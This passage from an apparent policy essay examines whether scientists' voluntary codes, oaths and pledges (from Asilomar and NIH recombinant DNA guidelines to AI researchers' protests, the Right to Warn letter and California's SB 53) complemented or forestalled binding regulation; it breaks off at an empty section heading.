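The experiments involved recombinant DNA, which scientists make by cutting DNA from different organisms and joining the pieces. Many researchers put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, and some worried that an altered strain might escape and spread disease. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, had planned an experiment using a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In 1971 a younger scientist telephoned to object, and Berg postponed the experiment, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Donald Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the dispute that followed.

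Berg later chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee, which on 18 July 1974 publicly asked scientists to defer two types of experiment. One could give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to appoint an advisory committee and write guidelines, so the scientists never offered their promise as a full substitute for official rules. They also had no particular law to forestall, since the first bill to regulate the research did not reach Congress until February 1977.

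By the time about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, from 24 to 27 February 1975, some of them did have legislation in mind. Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried aloud that one panel's strict recommendations might end up "crystallizing into legislation". On the third evening, a law professor explained how injured people could sue a laboratory and suggested that the Secretary of Labor might have the final say over the rules. Fredrickson writes that the lawyers' warnings made the scientists more determined to unite. The next morning, with only four or five voting against, they agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter safeguards for those that seemed more dangerous. Fear of outside control may help explain why they reached agreement, but it does not explain why they had stopped the experiments earlier.

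The conference represented only a small part of the profession and almost nobody outside it. Cobb (2025) points out in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas* that most molecular biologists took no part in the debate, and some may not have been interested. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, sent an open letter insisting that the public share in the decision, but the conference never formally discussed the letter. Alexander Capron, one of the lawyers who spoke, told Michigan Public (2025) 50 years later that worries about danger had prompted the meeting, but that most of the scientists there were more excited about the research ahead.

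### Grants as a means of enforcement

NIH's new advisory committee met the day after the conference and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. Scientists' goodwill would probably not have been enough for long. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Fredrickson writes that by 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their influence over researchers, while opponents in several towns threatened to win local restrictions or bans. He issued NIH's guidelines on 23 June 1976 without waiting for an environmental impact statement, although he knew opponents might sue.

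The guidelines banned some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others, from P1, the least restrictive, to P4, which called for airlocks and protective clothing. Although they were not regulations, and many of their instructions used "should" where a regulation would use "shall", a researcher who ignored them could lose government money. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant DNA on two patients without authorisation. In the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters reports that NIH penalised Cline's existing grants and restricted his chances of winning new ones for three years. Chemical companies in Responsible Care, by contrast, risked little by breaking its codes.

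By the spring of 1977, American scientists faced, or expected to face, several sets of rules:

| Rule | Date | Who had to comply | What a violator risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berg committee's moratorium | July 1974 | Nobody, formally | Colleagues' disapproval |
| NIH guidelines | June 1976 | Researchers with NIH grants, and soon those funded by other federal research agencies | Loss of grants |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordinance | February 1977 | Laboratories in the city | Action under the city's public health powers |
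| Federal bills | From February 1977, none passed | In the main bills, all American laboratories | Heavy penalties in some versions |

Johnson (1982) told Congress in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* that the guidelines did not apply to companies that took no federal money, although most industries chose to follow them. Grants were a powerful way to enforce the guidelines in the 1970s because the government paid for most of the research. Companies pay for most of the work on the largest AI models, so enforcing rules through grants would miss the developers that matter most.

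### Why Congress passed no law

At first, the scientists' caution made legislation more likely. Time's *Doomsday* describes how newspapers that had barely covered recombinant DNA ran alarming headlines after Asilomar, and Senator Edward Kennedy held his first hearings two months later. In July 1976 Kennedy and Senator Jacob Javits asked President Ford to extend the guidelines to all federal and private research. A committee of federal agencies concluded that this would require a new law, and on 1 April 1977 Kennedy introduced the administration's bill. The bill's supporters argued that without it, a company could do whatever it liked.

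Kennedy then revised the bill so heavily that many scientists turned against it. In June 1977, 137 people at the Gordon Conference, the annual meeting whose participants had raised the alarm in 1973, signed a letter to Congress opposing it, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. They had new evidence as well as an interest in the outcome. Experts on infection, whom the biologists had largely failed to consult earlier, thought it very unlikely that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* could cause an epidemic. Participants at a workshop that month in Falmouth, Massachusetts, reached the same conclusion. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, found it ironic that some of those who first raised the alarm were now trying to prevent the bill's strictest provisions.

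While others lobbied against a federal law, Harvard wanted one, provided that it overrode local rules. A moratorium in Cambridge had blocked some of the university's research for months, and it joined two other universities in forming a group called "Friends of DNA" and hiring a lobbyist. But Kennedy defended the right of towns to set stricter rules than the federal government. Chira reported in *Red Tape and DNA*, written for Harvard's student newspaper in June 1978, that a House committee had passed a bill with a strong federal override, while the Senate bill had none. Kennedy was reportedly losing interest in his own proposal.

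One breach of the guidelines briefly strengthened the case for a law. A laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, had cloned an insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. After a hostile Senate hearing in November 1977, Fredrickson concluded privately that relying on scientists' behaviour alone was futile. He thought the country needed a mild federal law within six months or would have to give up on self-regulation. Neither happened. NIH tightened its procedures and relaxed many of its technical restrictions, and the revised guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979. The health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked regulators such as the Food and Drug Administration to use their existing powers over private research, which Fredrickson welcomed as a possible alternative to a new law.

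### Did the guidelines forestall a statute?

Many scientists say, some with pride, that self-regulation prevented a law. *Pathogen Security*, an article on preventing the misuse of dangerous microbes, presents Asilomar as a precedent for codes of conduct and concludes, "By being proactive, scientists avoided restrictive legislation." Critics agree that it had this effect but object to it. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* reports that at the conference's 50th anniversary in 2025, the historian Luis Campos described three competing accounts of Asilomar: a model of responsible self-government, a needless disruption of research, and a self-serving attempt by an elite to escape oversight.

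These accounts treat several different actions as one. If Berg's committee had kept quiet in 1974, few legislators would have heard of recombinant DNA by 1977, and a federal law would have been less likely. If the scientists had issued their warning but NIH had written no guidelines, a law would have been more likely, because an alarmed public would have had nothing else to rely on. The guidelines therefore probably helped prevent a law that the warning had helped put on the agenda. They were not enough on their own, since Congress seriously considered legislation for two years after NIH issued them. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes the absence of a law to divisions within Congress, where some members wanted strong penalties, some trusted scientists, and others preferred to leave the matter to local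 governments.

The lobbying of 1977 is not a clear case of ethics crowding out policy either. Scientists told Congress that the danger was smaller than they had feared, and they were right: no new epidemic has come from a recombinant DNA laboratory. Critics at the time had reason to be suspicious, because the scientists who revised the estimate wanted to do the experiments. Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that NIH was weakening the guidelines without scientific criteria. But legislators who lost interest because the estimated risk had fallen were responding to evidence about the problem, not to the voluntary measure, as crowding out would require.

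The country may also have been better off without the statute. Even the guidelines, which were supposed to be easy to change, barely changed for two and a half years while the science advanced. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH committee set the research back by two or three years at most, and a law might have taken longer to correct. Nobody could have known this in 1976, and if the technology had proved more dangerous, the gap in coverage would have looked reckless.

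British scientists attended Asilomar too, and one of them, Sydney Brenner, helped to organise it, but Britain still adopted statutory regulations in 1978 that required laboratories to notify the authorities of genetic manipulation. Britain already had a general law on safety at work, passed in 1974, so ministers could regulate without introducing a new bill. That suggests that the lack of a suitable legal power in the United States mattered more than the voluntary rules did. Scientific bodies helped to shape policy in Europe as well. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) describes how the European Molecular Biology Organization played a key part in the guidelines on both sides of the ocean, and the European Community adopted binding directives on genetically modified organisms in 1990.

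### The city that wrote its own law

American towns adopted binding rules, which are missing from histories that stop at Congress. When Harvard planned a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, several of its biologists objected, some of them connected to Science for the People. They invited a city councillor to observe the argument, and in June 1976 a local newspaper put the dispute on its front page. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting Harvard, called hearings. That summer the council imposed a three-month moratorium, which it later extended by four months, and appointed a board of residents to examine the risk.

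Scheffler (2025), in *Asilomar Goes Underground*, argues that Cambridge succeeded because it treated recombinant DNA as a matter of public health, over which Massachusetts cities had broad powers. The scientists at Asilomar had treated it as a question of how to run an experiment, while Vellucci asked about sewers, neighbours and densely packed housing. In February 1977 the city council made the NIH guidelines compulsory, added health monitoring and other restrictions, and banned P4 work. David Baltimore, one of Asilomar's organisers, complained to MIT's provost that some research he wanted to do was legal under NIH's rules but forbidden in Cambridge.

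Scientists' sense of responsibility did contribute to this law, although the scientists involved were mostly not the ones who ran Asilomar. The dissenters gave the council its information and one of its arguments. They might have achieved nothing without a mayor who saw the issue as a popular cause.

Several companies came to prefer Cambridge, which had rules, to neighbouring cities without them. In 1980 the biotechnology firm Biogen chose Cambridge for its first American laboratory, partly because "the battle" there had already "been fought". Biogen's enquiry revealed that the city had accidentally repealed its ordinance two years earlier. The company helped to write a replacement, which the council passed in April 1981 by eight votes to one. Biogen accepted inspections and health monitoring but persuaded the city not to require a full public permit review every year. Another firm, the Genetics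 Institute, first tried to open in neighbouring Somerville, which had no rules. About 200 residents came to question the plan, the city refused a permit, and the company eventually moved to Cambridge.

By 2024, 90 communities in Greater Boston had rules on recombinant DNA. Companies could accept a strict law if they knew what it would say, and investors could estimate its cost. This does not prove that regulation made the industry grow, because Biogen and the Genetics Institute also wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. In California, some firms looked for towns with lenient rules.

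Another anniversary essay, *Taking responsibility*, argues that Asilomar-style self-regulation may give scientists autonomy in the short term but eventually creates distrust. The case of Somerville only partly supports this. One alderman asked how residents were supposed to feel if the technology had frightened experts five years earlier. His worry came from the scientists' warning, which they would have had to give under any system of regulation. Still, keeping the public out of the first decisions probably made it harder to reassure people later.

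### Codes of conduct after a failed treaty

The organisers of Asilomar left biological weapons largely aside. Cobb notes the absence of Matthew Meselson, a Harvard molecular biologist who campaigned against them and could have explained the threat. Governments had dealt with these weapons separately in the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans their development, production and stockpiling. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) observes that the convention came into force on 26 March 1975, a month after the conference. The convention was weak because members had no reliable way to check on one another.

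By 2001 negotiators had drafted a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required members to declare relevant facilities, answer questions about their declarations and accept investigations of suspicious sites or outbreaks. A permanent organisation would have overseen the system. Pearson, Dando and Sims (2002), in *The US Statement at the Fifth Review Conference*, record that over 50 of the roughly 55 negotiating states had spoken in favour of using the text as the basis for a decision. On 25 July 2001 the United States said that it could not support the draft "even with changes".

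President George W. Bush proposed a code of ethics for bioscientists three months later, on 1 November 2001, after letters containing anthrax had killed several Americans. The code, which was to have "universal recognition", was one of seven measures he suggested to strengthen the treaty. The others included national criminal laws against biological weapons and a United Nations procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks. Since the rejection came first, the code cannot have caused it. The proposal also came from the American government, not from scientists hoping to avoid inspection.

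The code could still have helped to prevent the protocol's revival. John Bolton, the American official who presented the proposals to treaty members on 19 November, said that they would do what none of the protocol's measures could, and would work quickly because they did not depend on long international negotiations. Pearson and his colleagues, who supported the protocol, replied that nearly all the proposals already appeared in the draft protocol or in earlier conference declarations. A provision on professional conduct could have been adopted together with inspections. Bolton offered such measures as a substitute for the protocol, although the negotiators had treated them as a complement to its other measures.

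Bolton's main objection to the protocol was that inspections would miss secret programmes while "lulling us into a false sense of security". This resembles the false hope that Loewenstein and his colleagues found in their experiments on nudges and carbon taxes. *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat* also says that one reason for the American withdrawal was the false impression that inspectors could verify compliance. A binding rule can therefore raise false hopes too, if people think it will detect more than it can. But the objection applies more strongly to a code of conduct, because a code has no means of detecting violations.

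On 7 December 2001, the last day of the conference, the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the meeting adjourned for a year. When it resumed in November 2002, members settled for a programme of annual discussions on five topics. The University of Bradford's *Lecture No 9* (2024) lists codes of conduct last, after topics such as disease surveillance and the investigation of alleged attacks. It also notes that several states were disappointed not to have a protocol.

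Members of the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention discussed codes of conduct for scientists in 2005. Freeman, the British diplomat who chaired that year's meetings, writes in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Meeting of Experts* (2013) that members had never before considered the subject in much detail. At the experts' meeting from 13 to 24 June, the United States said that a universal code was "not, in our view, feasible", although President Bush had asked for one with universal recognition less than four years earlier. In the same statement, reproduced by the news site Scoop, it added that ethical behaviour by scientists "complements" governments' own efforts to comply. In December, 87 states agreed to encourage voluntary codes and left the details to scientists, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Agree to Pursue Bio Codes of Conduct*.

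The United States had already decided not to support a protocol when the meetings took up codes. It is plausible that the annual programme as a whole gave diplomats something to do in place of negotiating a protocol, but codes were only one of its five topics. Without them, the protocol would still have lacked American support.

Other binding measures went ahead in the meantime. In 2004 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have and enforce domestic controls against the spread of biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. *Towards Better Governance on Biosafety and Biosecurity* cites China's export controls on biological materials and equipment as one response. Such controls cannot replace international inspections, but they bind companies and laboratories whether or not their staff have signed a code.

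China, with Pakistan, later proposed a model code for treaty members to consider. Researchers at Tianjin University developed it further with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of scientific academies, and published the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines in July 2021. The ten principles cover topics such as training, the publication of results and the duties of institutions. One is that scientists should know and follow the laws and treaties that apply to their work, which presupposes that binding rules exist. China's Biosecurity Law had taken effect that April.

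In December 2022, treaty members set up a working group that could consider legally binding measures and whose subjects included compliance and verification. Governments would have had little reason to reopen the question if two decades of talk about codes had persuaded them that they no longer needed verification. But the codes don't deserve credit for the working group, which shows only that interest in a binding system had survived.

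### The atomic scientists go to Washington

Some of the physicists who built the atomic bomb saw their responsibility differently. On 11 June 1945, two months before the bombing of Hiroshima, a committee at the University of Chicago led by the physicist James Franck sent a report to the US Secretary of War. The committee argued against a surprise nuclear attack on Japan. It also wrote that scientists could no longer disclaim responsibility for how others used their discoveries, because science could offer no effective defence against nuclear weapons and protection would have to come from political agreements.

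Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, made a purely personal response. He left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to building a bomb, and the project continued without him. Franck's committee also failed when the United States bombed Hiroshima without the demonstration the committee had recommended. But by then its members and their colleagues had begun to organise, and after the war they campaigned against a bill.

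On 3 October 1945 Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced a bill, drafted by the War Department, to create a commission for atomic energy. It allowed serving officers to hold the top positions and set severe penalties for breaches of secrecy. May's committee planned to deal with it quickly and held a single day of hearings on 9 October. Scientists from the wartime laboratories protested, came to Washington and explained nuclear physics to any member of Congress who would listen. May had to reopen the hearings. By November the scientists' local groups had formed a national federation, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists.

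The scientists disagreed. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, three of the country's best-known physicists, at first supported the May–Johnson bill because they wanted research to resume under some settled authority. The younger scientists thought military control would stifle research and make an arms race more likely. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill with a civilian commission, and the federation campaigned for it.

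President Truman signed a much amended version of McMahon's bill on 1 August 1946. The Atomic Energy Act created a commission of five civilians, which took over from the army at the start of 1947. The scientists did not get everything they wanted. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada had broken in February 1946, and Congress responded by adding a military liaison committee and strict controls on information, with a possible death sentence for the worst violations.

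The scientists probably changed the law. The May–Johnson bill had powerful backers and looked likely to pass until the scientists objected, and the delay gave McMahon time to write an alternative. They had help from White House officials who disliked the first bill and from senators who wanted their own committee to handle the subject. Without those allies, a few hundred physicists with no lobbying experience might have lost.

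The government already owned the bomb factories and had to put somebody in charge of them, so the scientists did not create the demand for regulation. The choice was between two binding laws. AI researchers who ask for legislation usually have the harder job of persuading Congress to regulate private companies at all. Still, the episode shows that a strong sense of personal responsibility does not necessarily draw scientists away from politics. These physicists entered politics because of it, and they spent their time on the text of a statute.

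They had less success with the larger aim of international control. In June 1946, the United States presented the United Nations with a plan to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. The Soviet Union objected to giving up its veto over punishments and wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons first. The two governments never agreed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

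## What do codes, oaths and pledges change among AI researchers?

The atomic scientists acted on their sense of responsibility by campaigning over the text of a law. A code of ethics usually has the more modest purpose of helping people make better decisions in their own work. Codes that did this well might be worth having even if they weakened support for regulation somewhat, but codes that do little would not make up for delaying a law.

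### Reading a code before deciding

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, has had a code of ethics since 1972 and describes it as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, tested whether the code affects such decisions in a study of 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants imagined joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the ACM code was central to the company's culture and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. All participants then said what they would do in 11 dilemmas, many adapted from questions programmers had posted online.

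The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that cut a car's emissions only when it detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code, 21 (43%) would have written such software, compared with 21 (38%) of the 56 who had not seen it.

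The experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 50 people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 27 percentage points on an evenly split question, and a smaller chance after correction for asking 11 questions. The largest gap among the professionals was 21 points, on a dilemma about intellectual property. The comparison group had also heard that the company took ethics seriously, so the experiment tested a written code against a general statement about ethics. Research in other fields is more encouraging. McNamara and colleagues list six studies in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two that found no effect.

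*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that several studies agree that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions. Teaching ethics may not do much better. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026) describes research by Hedayati-Mehdiabadi on computer science students taking an ethics course. When making decisions, few of them referred to the ethical theories they had learned.

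Many developers have never come across the code they are supposed to follow. Only 39 of the 105 professionals in the ACM experiment knew that the association had one. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) found that familiarity with ethical principles varied among 414 people who develop AI in 43 countries.

A news story may have influenced the students more than the code did. None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would have (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest teaching developers to connect their own decisions with notorious cases. But the study did not randomize which students knew about the scandal, and those who follow the news may be more careful anyway.

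Oaths involve more commitment than codes, and the Netherlands has made one compulsory in banking. Senior executives have had to swear it since 2013, and the government later extended it to staff who deal with clients or whose work affects the bank's risk. According to DutchNews.nl's *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), researchers who interviewed 800 bankers found that two thirds of staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it, although breaking it can lead to disciplinary proceedings.

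Reminding people of the oath at the right moment may still influence what they do. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent trained auditors to 201 Dutch financial advisers with a request that set the client's interests against the bank's. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor mentioned the oath directly. The law required all of them to take the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of the reminder, not the effect of taking the oath. AI engineers rarely meet the people their systems affect, so someone inside the company would have to remind them.

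### Ethics statements at a conference

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, began requiring authors to include a statement on the possible social consequences of their work, good and bad. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (2021) reports that Abuhamad and Rheault surveyed 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers that year, and found "nonchalance" about the requirement and a feeling that it was a "burden". Most had spent less than two hours on the statement. In her own account of the survey, *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (2020), Abuhamad still regards researchers as worth mobilising and discusses how to improve the requirement.

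*AI Ethics Statements* (2021) analyses all 1,898 of the statements, including how fully authors engaged with the task and which harms they mentioned. But authors wrote them after finishing the research, so the statements can't show whether anyone chose a different project.

Reviewers had more effect than the statements. They could flag a paper for ethical problems, and the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to a panel of ethics advisers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) reports that the conference rejected four of them and accepted seven others on condition that the authors revised the statement or removed problematic data. These were few compared with the 1,898 papers that carried statements, but in those cases the conference had the power to refuse publication. The National Institutes of Health had similar power over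 biologists who needed grants, but a conference has none over a company that doesn't want to publish.

### What happens when an engineer objects

Codes and training are based on the assumption that engineers do harm because they overlook ethical problems. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 software practitioners who had already noticed such a problem, and interviewed 21 of them. The most common worries were military uses (17 people), privacy (14), advertising (13) and surveillance (11).

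Engineers had the most success with narrow problems whose solution also suited the company. When one reported a possible error in software for checking the safety of construction cranes, the company investigated and found a mistake in the data. The same engineer had less success with a system that rounded GPS coordinates and would have wrongly denied some homeowners insurance. He proposed that the system flag borderline cases for a further check. The client refused, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

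Objecting to a whole business was harder still. A developer at a payday lender saw no point in complaining, because he would in effect have been asking the founders to close the company. He thought anyone with a concern that large should take it to legislators or the courts.

Some engineers worked slowly on purpose, asked for another project or quit. The effect of quitting depended on how easily the employer could replace them. One contractor turned down a job and learned that the company had hired someone else. He wondered whether it would have been better to take the contract and do the work badly. Another believed that his departure had doomed a project because nobody else on the team could build it. Refusal by someone with rare skills can therefore have a practical effect, though it matters less at a large company with many qualified applicants. Palantir's chief executive said that some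 of his favourite employees had left over the firm's work for US immigration enforcement, but the contract continued.

Engineers could act on their conscience more easily if they had savings, no dependants and a secure right to stay in the country. One interviewee explained that Indian engineers on American H-1B visas may have to leave if they don't find another job quickly. Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their figures don't show how common such concerns are. Only one interviewee was working at a very large technology company, and a leading AI researcher probably has more bargaining power than most of the people interviewed.

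Larger surveys suggest that regret is common and refusal less so. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) describes a survey of 421 developers by researchers in Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, yet 74% would build a feature that restricted "certain human freedoms or liberties". That phrase covers many products, including some lawful security tools, and the question was hypothetical. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) points to release deadlines as one source of pressure. Of 22 software practitioners who prioritized meeting them, 14 said that this interfered with ethical considerations.

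### Making ethics somebody's job

Large technology companies have hired people to work on ethics full time. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, 21 of whom had worked on ethics, mostly as employees of responsible AI programmes. Coworkers were generally friendly to these ethics workers, but most of the ethics workers had no authority to change a product or delay its launch, and they had to persuade each team separately. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make "a better product".

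Ordinary company routines made it harder for staff to promote ethics. Managers rewarded staff for revenue and user numbers, and few ethical improvements showed up in either. Frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships that persuasion depended on, and one intern had three bosses in three months. Ali and colleagues contacted product managers they knew at large firms, and of the six who replied, only one had heard of an ethics team at the company.

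Ethics staff who pressed a concern did so at their own risk. A man whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected to have to blow the whistle one day on a product just before its launch, and he would have had no protection. Several interviewees mentioned Timnit Gebru, who left Google's ethical AI team in 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

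These employees agreed that regulation would make executives take ethics seriously, especially if it came with fines. They also wanted legal standards because engineers kept asking them exactly how fair a model had to be, and they had no authoritative answer. Some worried that a uniform rule could do harm, for instance by making every platform collect data on its users' race or sex. If working on ethics made people feel that enough was being done, these employees should have been among the first to lose interest in regulation. But people who choose this career may have favoured regulation beforehand, so the interviews don't show that ethics work creates support for it. They do suggest that a law would make existing ethics staff more effective.

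Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, worry more about how corporate ethics jobs affect the wider debate. They attended industry meetings and interviewed 17 people who were responsible for ethics at technology companies or had made it a personal mission. They argue that companies fit ethics into three beliefs that already guide the industry: that talented people can handle any task, that technology can solve social problems, and that the market rewards the best solution. Codes, checklists and training follow from the first belief, because they rely on good engineers to make good decisions. When something goes wrong, the company can blame an engineer and keep its business model.

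This is close to Chater and Loewenstein's complaint about the personal carbon footprint, but an engineer has even less control over the important decisions than a consumer does. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) calls for engineers to deliberate more about ethics, though it concedes that whether to build a tool at all is a question for the business, not its developers.

Metcalf and colleagues also report that speakers at Silicon Valley ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation needed to "stave off" government rules. This is good evidence that forestalling regulation was a familiar motive by 2019, but they did not study legislators, so it does not show that the strategy worked. One interviewee found it easier to work on ethics without regulation, while others thought that companies would do profitable harm until the law stopped them.

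### The Google protest and the weapons pledge

Personal ethics could still lead to policy if engineers acted together. In a 2020 analysis, Haydn Belfield judged the AI community's activism a success and credited a shared culture built at the same conferences. Widder and colleagues reply that none of their interviewees who worked on AI felt organised, and hardly anyone suggested a union. Both accounts can be right, because the best-known protests took place at a few famous companies where Widder and colleagues interviewed almost nobody. In *Shaping AI from within*, Selling and Strimling (2026) describe research on AI developers as "limited and often contradictory".

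The protest over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, shows how much employees can win from a company. In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive to cancel Google's part in the project and promise never to build technology for warfare. About a dozen people resigned. In June the company told staff that it would not renew the contract, and a week later it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. The order of events is well documented, and the inference that the protest caused the decision is strong. The Pentagon continued the project with other contractors.

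The Google employees had asked for a company policy, and Google adopted one. In February 2025 Google removed the promise about weapons from its principles, which it could do on its own. A law would have been harder to withdraw. But there is no sign that Congress was about to ban such contracts in 2018 and held back because Google had acted.

The autonomous weapons pledge of July 2018 combined a personal promise with a request to governments. Its effect is hard to establish, because nobody has counted the weapons projects that signatories turned down, and many signatories may never have wanted such work. Governments have not adopted a treaty banning the weapons.

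### From the "Right to Warn" letter to whistleblower law

The clearest case of researchers' conscience leading to a statute began with the agreements that people signed when they left OpenAI. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then said it would not enforce those terms. On 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them came from conduct that was still legal.

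The letter asked only for voluntary commitments from companies, but some of its signatories soon called for legislation. In August 2024 William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, who had both left OpenAI, wrote in support of SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety that included protection for whistleblowers. In September more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, and Saunders testified before a US Senate subcommittee. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. The next year its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, introduced SB 53, which began as a narrower bill centred on whistleblower protection. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

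| What the letter asked of companies | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through pay already earned | Developers may not use contracts or policies to stop covered employees from reporting serious dangers to the authorities or to managers |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organisation | The largest developers must run an anonymous internal channel and send the person who reported a monthly update |
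| Freedom to raise concerns in public, provided that trade secrets stay protected | No equivalent |
| No retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels fail | Protection for reports to the authorities and inside the company, but not for going public |

SB 53 also meets the letter's main complaint about existing law, because a covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. However, the statute counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Dave and most of the other people Ali and colleagues interviewed worked on problems such as unfair treatment of different groups,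 so these provisions would seldom help them, although other laws might.

The texts of the letter and the law are public, as is the signatories' lobbying. It is an inference that the letter led to the law, and the timing limits how much of the law can be attributed to it. Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, four months before the letter, and the bill already included protections for whistleblowers. Ali and colleagues had recommended such protections in 2023. The idea therefore can't have come from the letter, but the letter gave legislators named witnesses and a scandal that was easy to explain. After SB 1047 was vetoed, the whistleblower protections still became law while the bill's much stronger duties did not, which suggests that the protections were among the easier parts to pass. In May 2025 Senator Charles Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI about its agreements the previous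 summer, introduced a federal bill to protect AI whistleblowers.

This is the best example of researcher ethics complementing policy. Employees first took a personal risk, then asked their employers for a promise, and some went on to ask for a law. Their request for voluntary commitments did not stop the legislature from passing one. The law reduces the personal risk of acting on conscience that Ali and colleagues described, at least for the few employees it covers. It will take some years of complaints and court cases to tell whether people use the protection.

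### Former employees and rival companies

In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, including Kokotajlo and Saunders, also filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, arguing that its non-profit should keep control of it. In May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control and cited discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The former employees may have influenced those discussions, but the attorneys general had legal powers of their own and OpenAI did not credit the brief.

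In February 2026 the US Department of Defense pressed Anthropic to drop its limits on using Claude models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. Employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, asking their own leaders to hold to the same limits. The human rights organisation Global Partners Digital (2026) took this as proof that people can challenge the idea that rapid deployment is inevitable. OpenAI soon announced its own agreement with the department, which it said respected similar limits. The letter may have strengthened those terms, but the public record doesn't show how much.

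Like the Maven protesters, these employees appealed to companies. Five months later, the AI company employees who wanted tools for slowing AI development appealed to the US government instead. Different people signed for different reasons, so this change doesn't show that experience with company promises taught AI workers to ask for public rules. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) offers another explanation for the activism: AI workers have gained influence because formal governance has retreated. If so, weak regulation and frequent protest would appear together even if the protests did not weaken regulation.

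## What do surveys of the public and of AI researchers show?

The most direct test of crowding out in AI would be to tell some people about a company's promise or a researchers' code of ethics, tell others nothing, and then ask everyone what they think of a law. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment, or one in which people are reminded of their own responsibility to use AI carefully. The closest studies either vary the rules that people consider or reassure them in some other way.

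### Experiments that come close

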